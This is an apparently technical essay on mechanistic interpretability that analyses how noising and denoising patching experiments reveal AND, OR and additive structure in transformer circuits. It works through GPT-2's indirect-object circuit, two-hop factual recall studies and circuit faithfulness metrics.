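Removing the head lowers the score from 0.7 to 0, and removing the counterweight raises it from 0.7 to 1. The separate drops, 0.7 and −0.3, add up to 0.4, but removing both components lowers the score by 0.7. The interaction is 0.7 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −0.3, which is OR-like, even though the counterweight can't produce the answer. So a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects does not by itself prove an OR gate.

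Removing a pure counterweight improves the score, while removing the eight backups in GPT-2 small lowered it by 0.30. But a counterweight that also makes a positive contribution of its own can match that result too. The logit difference was 1.27 without either group. If the name movers add 1.00, the backups add 1.02, and the name movers suppress the backups by 0.72 when both are present, the logit difference is 2.57 with both groups, 2.29 with only the backups, and 2.27 with only the name movers, exactly as measured. The match is not evidence for this model, because four adjustable numbers can fit any four results. But it does mean we cannot tell from those four results whether the backups switch on or respond in proportion.

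L9H9 is harder to explain with the linear account. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that denoising it had a much larger effect than noising it, whereas a purely linear counterweight would make the two effects equal. Some part of the network must therefore respond to L9H9 differently in clean and corrupted runs.

Copy suppression could do this. L10H7 lowers the score of "Mary" by attending to an earlier "Mary" in the text, and the corrupted prompts in that experiment contained three unrelated names instead. Restoring L9H9's output would then bring back the prediction without the suppression. In the toy model, the counterweight would work only in the clean run:

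noising effect = 1 − g

denoising effect = 1

As g approaches 1, these results approach those of an OR gate, even though there is still only one route to the answer. The two negative heads account for 39% of the repair in this task, so suppression probably explains only part of L9H9's gap.

### Separating a counterweight from a gate

A linear response does not rule out an OR gate either. In the earlier formula for a dormant backup, score = q + (1 − q) × b, the backup contributes (1 − q) × b. As the primary heads weaken and q falls from 1 to 0, the contribution of a clean backup (b = 1) rises linearly from 0 to 1. The formula is OR-like because a corrupted backup (b = 0) contributes nothing, no matter how weak the primary heads become.

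To separate these cases, researchers could weaken a head in small steps on individual prompts and measure a later component's contribution at each step. They would need to do this once with the rest of the input clean and once with it corrupted. The toy models predict these results:

| Later component | Clean surroundings | Corrupted surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| linear counterweight | rises steadily from negative to zero | same |
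| copy suppression, with the name missing from the corrupted prompt | rises from negative to zero | no response |
| gradual OR-like backup | rises steadily from zero to positive | no response |
| backup with a threshold | stays at zero, then jumps | no response |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* already measures repair by holding one later component at its intact output during the ablation, but it uses full ablation, which gives only one point on each curve. Ahmad and colleagues measured several points, but only with the surrounding components clean. They tested their predictions on averages over prompts.

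## Multi-step lookups as an AND-like arrangement

Language models often answer a question in two steps, using the result of one lookup to make another. Researchers usually treat such lookups as AND-like because the answer fails if either step fails. But whether the two steps act as an AND gate depends on which words the corrupted prompt changes and on whether the later step can recompute its output.

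### The toy circuit, path by path

In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, the corrupted prompt replaces both "Nobel" and "Peace" with random words. Noising identifies every part of the circuit: the embeddings of the two words, the head that copies "Nobel", and the neuron that promotes "Prize". Denoising identifies only the neuron.

Let h be the "Nobel" signal from the head and p the "Peace" signal, each equal to 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. The neuron's output is:

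n = h × p

Restoring only one signal leaves the other at 0, so their product is still 0, but restoring the neuron itself skips the multiplication. A late component can therefore pass the sufficiency test no matter how many earlier components the behavior needs.

Path patching can find the parts that denoising misses. It changes the signal that one component sends to another without changing what the first component sends elsewhere. In the toy circuit, restoring the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize". When noising, the researcher corrupts every path outside a chosen set, so the set must include those two paths and the path from the head to the neuron. Denoising doesn't need to restore this third path separately, because the head recomputes its output from its restored input and passes the result to the neuron.

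### When a chain behaves like an AND gate

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND structures can appear in real transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one. Dependence alone is not enough, however. Suppose that the prompt determines A, A determines B, and B determines the answer, with no other inputs. Three experiments on this chain give:

| Experiment | On A | On B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt this link in a clean run and let later steps recompute | answer lost | answer lost |
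| Restore this link in a corrupted run and let later steps recompute | answer returns | answer returns |
| Run only this link on the clean prompt and hold the other at its corrupted value | no answer | no answer |

The first two experiments show that each link is individually necessary and sufficient, because the signal in a pure chain must pass through every link. The proof that only one component can pass both tests does not apply here, because A feeds into B.

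The third experiment tests whether A or B is sufficient in isolation. If only A runs, its signal stops at B. If only B runs, it computes its output from A's corrupted value. The answer appears only when both run, which matches the truth table of an AND gate.

Ordinary denoising gives an AND-like result when a step in the chain, such as the neuron in the toy circuit, needs another input that the corrupted prompt has also changed. Because the step needs both inputs, the result remains AND-like even when every later step is free to recompute.

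### One changed word or two

The correct completion of "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is "Austin". This prompt has become a standard example since Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. An idealized model uses two paths to answer it. The city path goes from Dallas to Texas, and the attribute path carries the information that the answer should be a capital. The model combines them to find the capital of Texas.

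Suppose first that the corrupted prompt changes only the city, from Dallas to Oakland, so that the answer becomes Sacramento. If we replace the Texas signal with the California signal in the clean run, the model no longer answers Austin, and if we insert the Texas signal into the corrupted run, it answers Austin again. The city path therefore passes the tests of both necessity and sufficiency. The attribute path fails both, because the requested attribute is the capital in both prompts and patching that path changes nothing.

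Now suppose that the corrupted prompt asks for the largest city of the state containing Oakland. The two signals can combine in four ways:

| State signal | Attribute signal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | capital | Austin |
| Texas | largest city | Houston |
| California | capital | Sacramento |
| California | largest city | Los Angeles |

Noising either signal changes the answer from Austin to Houston or Sacramento, so both are necessary. Starting from Los Angeles, denoising either signal also gives Houston or Sacramento, so neither is sufficient. The verdict on each path depends on the choice of corrupted prompt:

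| Corrupted prompt changes | City path | Attribute path |
|---|---|---|
| the city | necessary and sufficient | neither |
| the attribute | neither | necessary and sufficient |
| both | necessary only | necessary only |

Even the last row does not prove that the model computes an AND. Suppose that the Texas signal adds 2 to the logit of every city in Texas, that the capital signal adds 2 to the logit of every state capital, and that the California and largest-city signals work the same way. Austin's logit is then 4 with both signals, 2 with only one and 0 with neither. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the signals are additive. The model still gives the right answer in all four cases, because only the right city receives both contributions. The AND gate comes from choosing the city with the highest logit. A researcher who recorded only the model's answers could not tell this arrangement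 from one where a neuron fires only for Texas and "capital" together.

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Attention can create a conjunction before the model chooses an output. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, rely on previous-token heads in earlier layers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, examined this lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The lookup has two steps:

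1. At the word "Sally", previous-token heads attend to the word before it and record that this was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", induction heads search the earlier text for the name of an aunt. They find the record at "Sally", attend to that position and copy the name to the output.

To decide where to attend, a head computes a query from the current position and a key from each earlier position, and multiplies them to get a score. Kamath and colleagues split the query and the key into features, which are learned units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. The score is then roughly a sum of terms of this form:

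strength of query feature × strength of key feature × fixed weight

Each term is zero if either feature is absent, so it works like the neuron in the toy circuit. The previous-token heads supply a key feature, which has no effect through this term unless the matching query feature is also present.

To test this, the researchers chose 3% to 10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from their keys at "Sally". They removed the features only when calculating attention scores, so the heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead, so the features are necessary for the lookup. The researchers did not test sufficiency, which would require adding the same features to a name that does not follow "Aunt".

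It was also hard to show necessity by changing only a few heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they needed to change many because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many changes. The AND is therefore between the two steps, and several heads within a step can be interchangeable.

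The choice of corrupted prompt is harder here than in the Dallas example because the lookup depends on a match. An idealized induction head that compares the two titles exactly would still produce "Sally" if both changed from "Aunt" to "Doctor", because they would still match. If only the first changed, the previous-token head would pass both tests. To reveal the AND gate, the corrupted prompt needs two new titles that differ from each other, such as "Doctor Sally" followed later by "Captain". The query and key then match only if both are restored.

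L5H5, an induction head in GPT-2 small, fits this pattern. It ranked high by noising but had almost no denoising effect when the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names.

### Swapping Texas for California

To study the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers with 30 million features. They traced how these features influenced one another on the prompt and sorted the important ones into groups. In the graph of these groups, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then promote Austin together, partly through a "say Austin" group. The graph also has a link from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

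The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" stopped the model from completing the sentence with a capital.

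These experiments test necessity, and they support the view that two separate paths meet late in the network. However, the researchers set the inhibited features to a negative multiple of their normal value. This goes beyond removing the features and may do more damage, so the results may overstate how much the model needs each group.

They then inhibited the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment can be read as a test of necessity or of sufficiency, depending on which prompt counts as clean. If the Dallas prompt is clean, the swap is a form of noising and shows that the Texas features are necessary for "Austin", whereas if the Oakland prompt is clean, it is a form of denoising and shows that the California features are sufficient for "Sacramento".

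The swap is limited evidence of sufficiency because the researchers could adjust how strongly they activated the new features, and some swaps that inserted something other than a US state needed stronger activation. Restoring a feature to its natural value would be stronger evidence. Both prompts also ask for a capital, so the city-only row of the table predicts a pass on both tests. The swap therefore confirms that the state is an intermediate step but does not test for an AND gate between the state and the attribute.

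The swap also tests whether the direct link can produce "Austin" on its own. If it could, the answer should have survived the loss of the "Texas" features, but it did not, at least while the "California" features were pushing toward another answer. The link may still contribute to Austin's score in the normal run. If so, the "Dallas" features, which feed both routes, would matter more than the "Texas" features.

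Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, so this example is clearer than most.

### The same question in open models

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar circuit without training a replacement model. They used 50 questions about state capitals and worked directly with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a large estimated influence on the output. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Only two of the 23 were in the "Texas" cluster.

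They multiplied the activity of each cluster by a number between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capitals of other states, as in Haiku. These are tests of necessity, and the same caution about negative values applies. The null result for "state" is hard to interpret, because the word may matter little in this question or neurons outside the cluster may carry the same information.

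A single neuron in layer 23 gave the clearest indication of two separable steps. On all 50 questions, the researchers varied its activity from zero to twice its normal value, a range that doesn't reverse its sign. In most cases they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". "Texas" is the expected answer if the model completed the first step but not the second. The researchers did not test whether restoring this neuron, or any of the clusters, would bring back the capital in a corrupted run.

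Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, extended the evidence to 100 questions in Gemma-2-2B, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. They used a language model to sort the features, and it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of the questions. In two of the other three, the features were present but the sorting missed them. Setting the intermediate group to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised that probability, even on questions that Gemma originally got wrong.

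Zeroing the features is a fairer test of necessity than reversing them. Doubling them does not test sufficiency, because the prompt still contains the city and the request for a capital. Doubling shows that a stronger signal about the state helps when the other input is present, which would be true of both an AND-like and an additive arrangement.

### The order of the steps

The first large studies of two-step recall, in 2024, tested whether models use an intermediate answer, which researchers call the bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. For the first step, they measured how strongly the model's internal state pointed to "Stevie Wonder" with this prompt and with one that named a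 different song. It pointed more strongly with the right song about 70% of the time.

For the second step, they calculated whether a tiny increase in this signal would make the output more like the model's answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It would in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Both steps succeeded together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Neither measurement tests necessity or sufficiency, because the first compares two prompts without intervening inside the model and the second finds the direction of a very small effect.

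To find where the steps occur, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, inserted the model's internal states into a separate prompt designed to elicit a description, and checked which entity the model described. The bridge usually appeared in early layers, at the last word of its description in the original prompt. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last word of the whole prompt. As a test of necessity, they also blocked attention between these two positions for seven layers at a time. Using this test or either of two decoding methods, they detected important information passing between the positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered cases, depending on the model. Because a case counted if any of the three methods detected it, the share in which blocking attention broke the answer may be lower.

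They suspected that some questions fail because the model finds the bridge only after it has passed the layers that store the second fact. To check this, they copied an internal state from a later layer to an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This repaired 32% to 66% of the failed cases in which the model knew both facts separately. It is a kind of sufficiency test, since supplying the later state earlier was enough to produce the answer. But they counted a case as repaired if any pair of layers worked, so the figures are upper limits.

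Later work suggests that the strict order does not hold for longer questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used questions with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-step question was first readable at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge was first readable at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal for two-step questions. An answer that appears before the bridge cannot have come from a simple chain through that bridge, although the model does not necessarily use an answer that is readable. Their causal experiment replaced clean activity with activity from a run with noise added to the subject's name, so it tested necessity but not sufficiency.

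The two inputs to a single lookup can also arrive at different layers. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) examined prompts that combine a relation with an item, such as a grammatical tense with a verb, and found that the two start to control the output at different layers at the final position. A patch at that position between those layers could therefore transfer only one input, and would look like one input to an AND gate. A patch a few layers later would transfer both and appear sufficient.

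### Why two-step recall fails

An AND-like lookup fails if any input is missing, but the kind of wrong answer can help show which one. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". In 568 cases about people, the model favored the right person 52.3% of the time. In 42.4% it favored the bridge, here Mozart's mother, and in 5.3% it applied the second relation to the original person and favored Mozart's own spouse. So most errors looked as if the model had completed the first step but not the second.

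Yu and colleagues traced how individual neurons contributed to the output. In the failed cases, the model relied heavily on a late internal state that already favored the bridge as an answer. This state activated some of the knowledge needed for the second step, but it raised the bridge's score even more. A modification that lets early layers use later states improved accuracy on five datasets, which is consistent with the idea that the bridge often becomes available too late.

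Timing cannot be the only cause. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models invented facts, such as who Russ is married to and where that person was born. The models learned the separate facts but did no better than chance when they had to combine them without writing out the steps. In Llama 3 8B, they then trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24 so that the facts were in the right order, but the model still failed. Models succeeded when the two facts appeared in the same training document, or when one of them was a real fact learned in the original training.

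Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested both the necessity and the sufficiency of the bridge. Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to change facts, for example by making a person a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new fact 97% to 100% of the time. But when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they often used the old country or answered "Japan". On 213 questions of this kind, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was about 30%.

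For the sufficiency test, Shi took the internal state that the original model produces when it reads "This is about Japan" and inserted it where the fine-tuned model should have represented the person's country. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions started between 21% and 28% and rose to about 55% in Qwen2.5, between 35% and 45% in Llama 3, and between 45% and 51% in Qwen3. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. For the necessity test, Shi put the old country back into models already trained to represent the new one correctly, and accuracy fell from between 51% and 53% to between 12% and 31%.

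The bridge therefore passes both tests on many of these questions. As in the Oakland swap, we should expect this when the prompt keeps the requested attribute fixed. But a correct bridge is not always enough, even in the original models. Inserting one gave only 57% to 68% accuracy, although the models recalled 86% to 91% of the second facts correctly when asked directly.

A lookup can fail even after the bridge is in place. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on a large set of symbolic facts, and gave it practice in combining only some of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had served as a second step during training, but consistently failed if it had seen that fact only on its own.

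Zhang and colleagues tested the bridge on questions that the model could answer. When they replaced the bridge's internal state with random noise, the model could no longer answer correctly, so the state was necessary. They also replaced it with the same entity's state from a different fact, and changed the state at the second relation so that it could not already contain the answer. Late in training, the model still answered correctly, so the new bridge state was sufficient as long as the prompt supplied the relation.

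On the questions the model got wrong, the early layers still produced a suitable bridge, but the later layers had not learned to use it with the second fact. When the model processed that fact alone, its early layers already produced the answer, and the later layers only had to convert it into an output. Training the later layers to look up facts from internal states greatly improved the results. So did a design that ran the same four layers twice, which let the second step use the same knowledge as the first.

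## Circuits that combine AND, OR and additive parts

The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small contains both kinds of arrangement. The name movers need the S-inhibition heads to steer them toward the right name, which is AND-like, while the name movers and their backups can partly replace each other, which is OR-like. The simplest formula that combines the two is:

behavior = A AND (B OR C)

A is the steering step, B is a primary copying head and C is its backup. The formula is a schematic of the circuit, not a measured diagram.

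### One steering step and two copying heads

Suppose that the researcher tests these parts in isolation, holding the rest at uninformative values. The behavior then depends on which parts are clean:

| Clean parts | Behavior |
|---|---|
| none, or any one | absent |
| B and C | absent |
| A and B | present |
| A and C | present |
| A, B and C | present |

A is necessary but not sufficient, because steering alone copies nothing. B is not necessary, because without it the model still has A and C, and it is not sufficient, because a copying head alone has no signal about which name to copy. The same is true of C. Single-part tests would therefore find the steering step but miss both copying heads.

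Testing the parts in pairs shows that {A, B} and {A, C} are the two minimal sufficient sets. {A} and {B, C} are minimal blocking sets because removing either set interrupts both routes.

The gate between two parts also depends on the state of the third:

| Pair | Interaction if the third part is clean | Interaction if it is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | −1 (OR) | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | +1 (AND) |
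| A and C | 0 | +1 (AND) |

Removing pairs from a clean run will reveal the OR gate but neither AND gate. Restoring pairs in a corrupted run will reveal the AND gates but not the OR gate, because B and C have no effect while A is corrupted. So the rule that denoising finds OR gates fails when the OR gate depends on another part that is still corrupted.

Measurements on GPT-2 small fit the schematic only loosely. Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run brings back most of the preference for the right name, because its saved output already reflects the steering. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers the whole logit difference, because the copying heads work on both prompts. Removing both the name movers and the eight known backups leaves about half of the logit difference, whereas the formula predicts none.

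### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit as a whole. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when the researcher replaces every head outside C with its average output. The criteria use these quantities:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness for a set K = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

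minimality score of a part v = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

A circuit is faithful if the first quantity is small, so that the circuit performs about as well as the model. It is complete if the second quantity is small for every set K of its parts, so that the circuit and the model perform similarly when the same parts are removed from both. It is minimal if, for every part v, some set K of other parts makes the third quantity large.

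Their example is a model with two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR. C₁ alone is faithful, because it produces the whole behavior. But it is incomplete. If K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model still has C₂ and works as before. The two circuits together are complete. They are also minimal, because once C₂ is gone, removing any part of C₁ destroys the behavior.

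Wang and colleagues use "minimal" in a weaker sense than it has in "minimal sufficient set". They require only that each part matter after some other parts have been removed. C₁ and C₂ together are not a minimal sufficient set, since either is enough. By Wang and colleagues' criteria, {A, B, C} in the schematic is faithful, complete and minimal, while {A, B} is faithful and minimal but incomplete.

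Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, reach the same verdicts with a similar example, in which node A performs the first half of a task and either B or C performs the second half. Their score gives half the marks for each half of the task, so A and the OR gate contribute additively. Scoring the task as pass or fail would turn the example into A AND (B OR C). They note that completeness requires a circuit to include every backup, even one that is normally inactive, and that there are reasonable arguments for and against this requirement.

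They also object to how the criteria work in practice. Completeness already includes faithfulness, which is the case where K is empty. A circuit with a harmful extra part therefore counts as incomplete, and removing that part can make it "complete". Minimality considers one part at a time, so its result depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If a model contains two useless nodes that always output +1 and −1, removing either one changes the total, so both appear to be needed. If the researcher treats the two as a single node, that node is clearly unnecessary.

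### A faithful but incomplete circuit

The 26-head IOI circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, with a faithfulness gap of 0.46 on an original logit difference of 3.56. Every part passed the minimality test, though some scored only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues could not test completeness on every subset of the 26 heads, because there are about 67 million. They tried ten random sets, each class of heads, and ten sets built one part at a time to maximize incompleteness. Incompleteness scores were small for the random sets and the classes, but reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, for the sets built to maximize it.

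The first figure of 87% means that the intact circuit does most of the task. The second means that removing a particular set of parts can make the circuit and the full model differ by almost as much as the entire original effect. The sets that caused the largest differences mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them. The circuit therefore leaves out interactions that do not fit the account of name movers and backups.

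A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness cannot detect a missing OR input. Wang and colleagues left out the backups and the negative name movers, and the faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than for the full circuit. When they removed whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model performed much better, which revealed the omission. When they removed sets of heads chosen to expose differences, the simpler and full circuits did about equally badly.

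A faithfulness score also needs a baseline. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied the same criteria to a circuit for learning from examples in a prompt. On one version of the task, the full model's margin for the right answer was 0.55. Keeping only the circuit lowered the margin by 0.28, while keeping only a random set of about the same size lowered it by 0.65 and keeping no heads lowered it by 0.69. These results used replacement values from matching prompts. Less careful choices of replacement values moved the results by up to 1, more than the whole margin.

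Exhaustive tests are possible if the circuit is small enough. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained models to concentrate a behavior in fewer connections while keeping their outputs close to the original model's. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs, few enough to test all of them. Of 19 circuits tested this way, 11 had no smaller subset that was still faithful. Removing pairs also revealed dependencies that removing single connections had missed. However, the training may eliminate redundancy that the original model had. For the IOI task, the training produced a circuit of 24 heads, 17 of which have known roles. Senthil Kumar describes this circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

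### Sorting connections into three gates

Chen and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to separate the gates within a circuit. They classify edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. A component that receives several edges forms an AND gate if it needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each adds its own share.

One method for finding the gates is to search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. An edge is labeled AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do.

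A toy transformer shows how different search methods handle the gates. Two heads each output 1 when intact and 0 when removed, and x is their sum. The next step computes one of two functions:

AND: max(0, x − 1)

OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

In the clean run, x = 2. A small change in x alters the AND output but not the OR output, so a method that estimates effects from gradients finds both AND edges and neither OR edge. A greedy search, which removes edges one after another, keeps whichever OR edge it tests second, because removing the first has no effect but then removing the second would lower the output from 1 to 0. In the corrupted run, x = 0 and the results for the two gates are reversed.

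### The smallest faithful and complete circuits

Chen and colleagues derive two rules from these definitions. The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

Here, unlike in Wang and colleagues' definition, a circuit is complete if removing all of it from the model does as much damage as possible. A faithful circuit is then a sufficient set and a complete one is a blocking set, which explains why the rules for AND and OR gates mirror each other. An AND gate needs all its edges to produce the behavior, so cutting any one of them destroys it. An OR gate needs only one edge, so a researcher must cut all of them to destroy the behavior. An ADDER gate loses part of its effect with each missing edge, so faithful and complete circuits both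 need all its edges.

The rules assume that each gate's receiving component connects directly to the output, as Chen and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper. They can overcount when one gate feeds another. In A AND (B OR C), four edges carry the signal: one from each of B and C to the OR gate, one from the OR gate to the AND gate, and one from A to the AND gate. The complete-circuit rule asks for both OR edges and one AND edge, but cutting the edge from A is enough. The table compares the rules with the true minimum for this circuit and for one with two separate routes:

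| Circuit | Faithful: rule | Faithful: true minimum | Complete: rule | Complete: true minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND (B OR C) | 3 edges | 3 edges | 3 edges | 1 edge |
| (A AND B) OR (C AND D) | 5 edges | 3 edges | 4 edges | 2 edges |

In the second circuit, a faithful set needs only one route, so it can omit both edges of the other AND gate.

Chen and colleagues tested whether combining noising and denoising gives more complete circuits. They removed 500-edge circuits from GPT-2 small and measured its accuracy on the IOI task. Lower accuracy means that the circuit included more of what the model uses. With a gradient method, accuracy was 61% after removing the circuit found by noising, 41% for denoising and 38% for both combined. With a greedy search, the figures were 53%, 51% and 51%. The gain over noising alone was large with the gradient method, which misses every OR edge under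 noising, and most of that gain came from denoising. The combined circuits also varied less between runs, as the theory predicts if the search no longer has to choose one edge from each OR gate. With the gradient method, they were clearly more faithful than circuits found by noising alone, but with the greedy search the two were about equally faithful.

### Removing one edge and removing two

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges with the same label from the same receiving component. They measured the component's remaining effect by KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's whole set of next-token probabilities changes. For gates with two edges, the results were:

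| Label | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.00 | +0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

The interactions, calculated from the other columns, have the expected signs and are close to the values for ideal gates. KL divergence is nonlinear, so it could create some of this pattern by itself. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in logits, so one of two equal, additive edges would keep about a quarter of the joint effect. The AND edges kept only 4% to 8%, so the nonlinearity probably does not explain the whole result.

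### Labels that depend on the disagreement

Chen and colleagues label the gates using the disagreement between noising and denoising that the gates are supposed to explain. They label an edge AND if noising finds it and denoising misses it, so the fact that noising finds all the AND edges cannot be evidence that the network contains AND gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same labels, derived the same way, in a study of post-training.

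The removal test only partly answers this objection. For two edges, noising compares the state with both intact to the states with one intact, and denoising compares the states with one intact to the state with neither. If the rest of the network were the same in both tests, the labels alone would determine the pattern in the table. But denoising takes place in a corrupted run, while the removal test appears to start from a clean one. The removal test therefore adds a check that the pattern also holds when the rest of the network is clean.

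Chen and colleagues argue that the labels AND, OR and ADDER cover every edge that either search finds. This is true only because each of those edges must be in one circuit, the other or both. It does not show that three gates are enough. An XOR of three components passes both tests, so its edges would get the ADDER label, and they acknowledge that their method cannot identify XOR gates. A majority vote of three components fails both tests, so its edges would get no label. In the schematic, A would count as an AND input, but B and C would be missing from the circuit if the researcher changed one part at a time.

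The sizes of the two circuits can also cause edges to be mislabelled. Suppose a network has 30 AND edges, 30 OR edges and 40 ADDER edges. Noising and denoising should each find 70. If the denoising search stops at 50 edges and misses 20 ADDER edges, those 20 will get the AND label because only noising found them. If the denoising circuit is too large, ADDER edges can get the OR label instead.

Chen and colleagues looked for the best ratio of noising to denoising circuit sizes by checking how closely the labeled edges matched the expected results of removing one edge or two. The best noising circuits were only 3% to 12% larger than the denoising circuits, so the team settled on equal sizes. Because those expected results helped to set the sizes, the removal test is weaker as independent evidence. Equal sizes also force the numbers of AND and OR edges to be equal, since the two circuits share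 all their ADDER edges. The method would therefore mislabel some edges in a network with many AND edges and few OR edges.

### What the gates connect

The functions of the connected heads provide stronger support, because the labels don't depend on them. Chen and colleagues compared their edges with the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, name movers received AND edges from both S-inhibition heads and induction heads. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed the same S-inhibition head. We would expect this pattern if the components joined by an AND gate perform different necessary functions and those joined by an OR gate are interchangeable.

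The comparison covers one task and one search method, and Chen and colleagues did not compare the pattern to one from randomly assigned labels. OR gates also tended to connect nearby layers, where heads often have the same function, so layer position could explain part of the pattern.

ADDER gates often combined MLP outputs or joined early and late functions. The contributions of the three name movers were summed at the final output. This agrees with *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which found that removing them had nearly additive effects.

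Across three tasks, ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, while AND and OR gates contributed similar, smaller amounts. This suggests that much of the circuit is additive and that AND and OR gates modify it. But the way edges are labeled favors this result, because an ADDER edge must have a large enough effect in both tests, while an AND or OR edge needs one in only one test. The proportions also depended on the search method. A greedy search found similar numbers of each gate, while a method that learns which edges to keep found far more ADDER edges.

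### Several multi-layer paths to one fact

An OR gate can also join whole sequences of steps. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for such sequences in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". These prompts ask for a single fact, unlike two-hop questions, but the model may still process the name in several layers before it can retrieve the answer.

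Their method finds a path of layers in three steps:

1. Find the earliest layer after which the model no longer needs to update its representation of "Angela Merkel" to answer "German".
2. Start from the initial embedding of the name and skip as many layers as possible. Fill the skipped layers with activity from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer is no longer "German", try a shorter skip.
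3. Repeat from the layer reached until the representation is sufficient for the answer.

The illustrated path goes from the embedding to layer 4 and then to layer 8. The layers on a path are AND-like in the isolation sense, because skipping any one of them during the search stopped the model from producing the answer.

Hochman and colleagues then allowed the search to use later layers. It found a different path to the same answer in 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen. On average, these paths were longer and ended much deeper in the network:

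| | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, including the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |

Each path could produce the answer on its own while the skipped layers carried information about someone else. The arrangement therefore resembles (A AND B) OR (C AND D), where each letter is a processing step.

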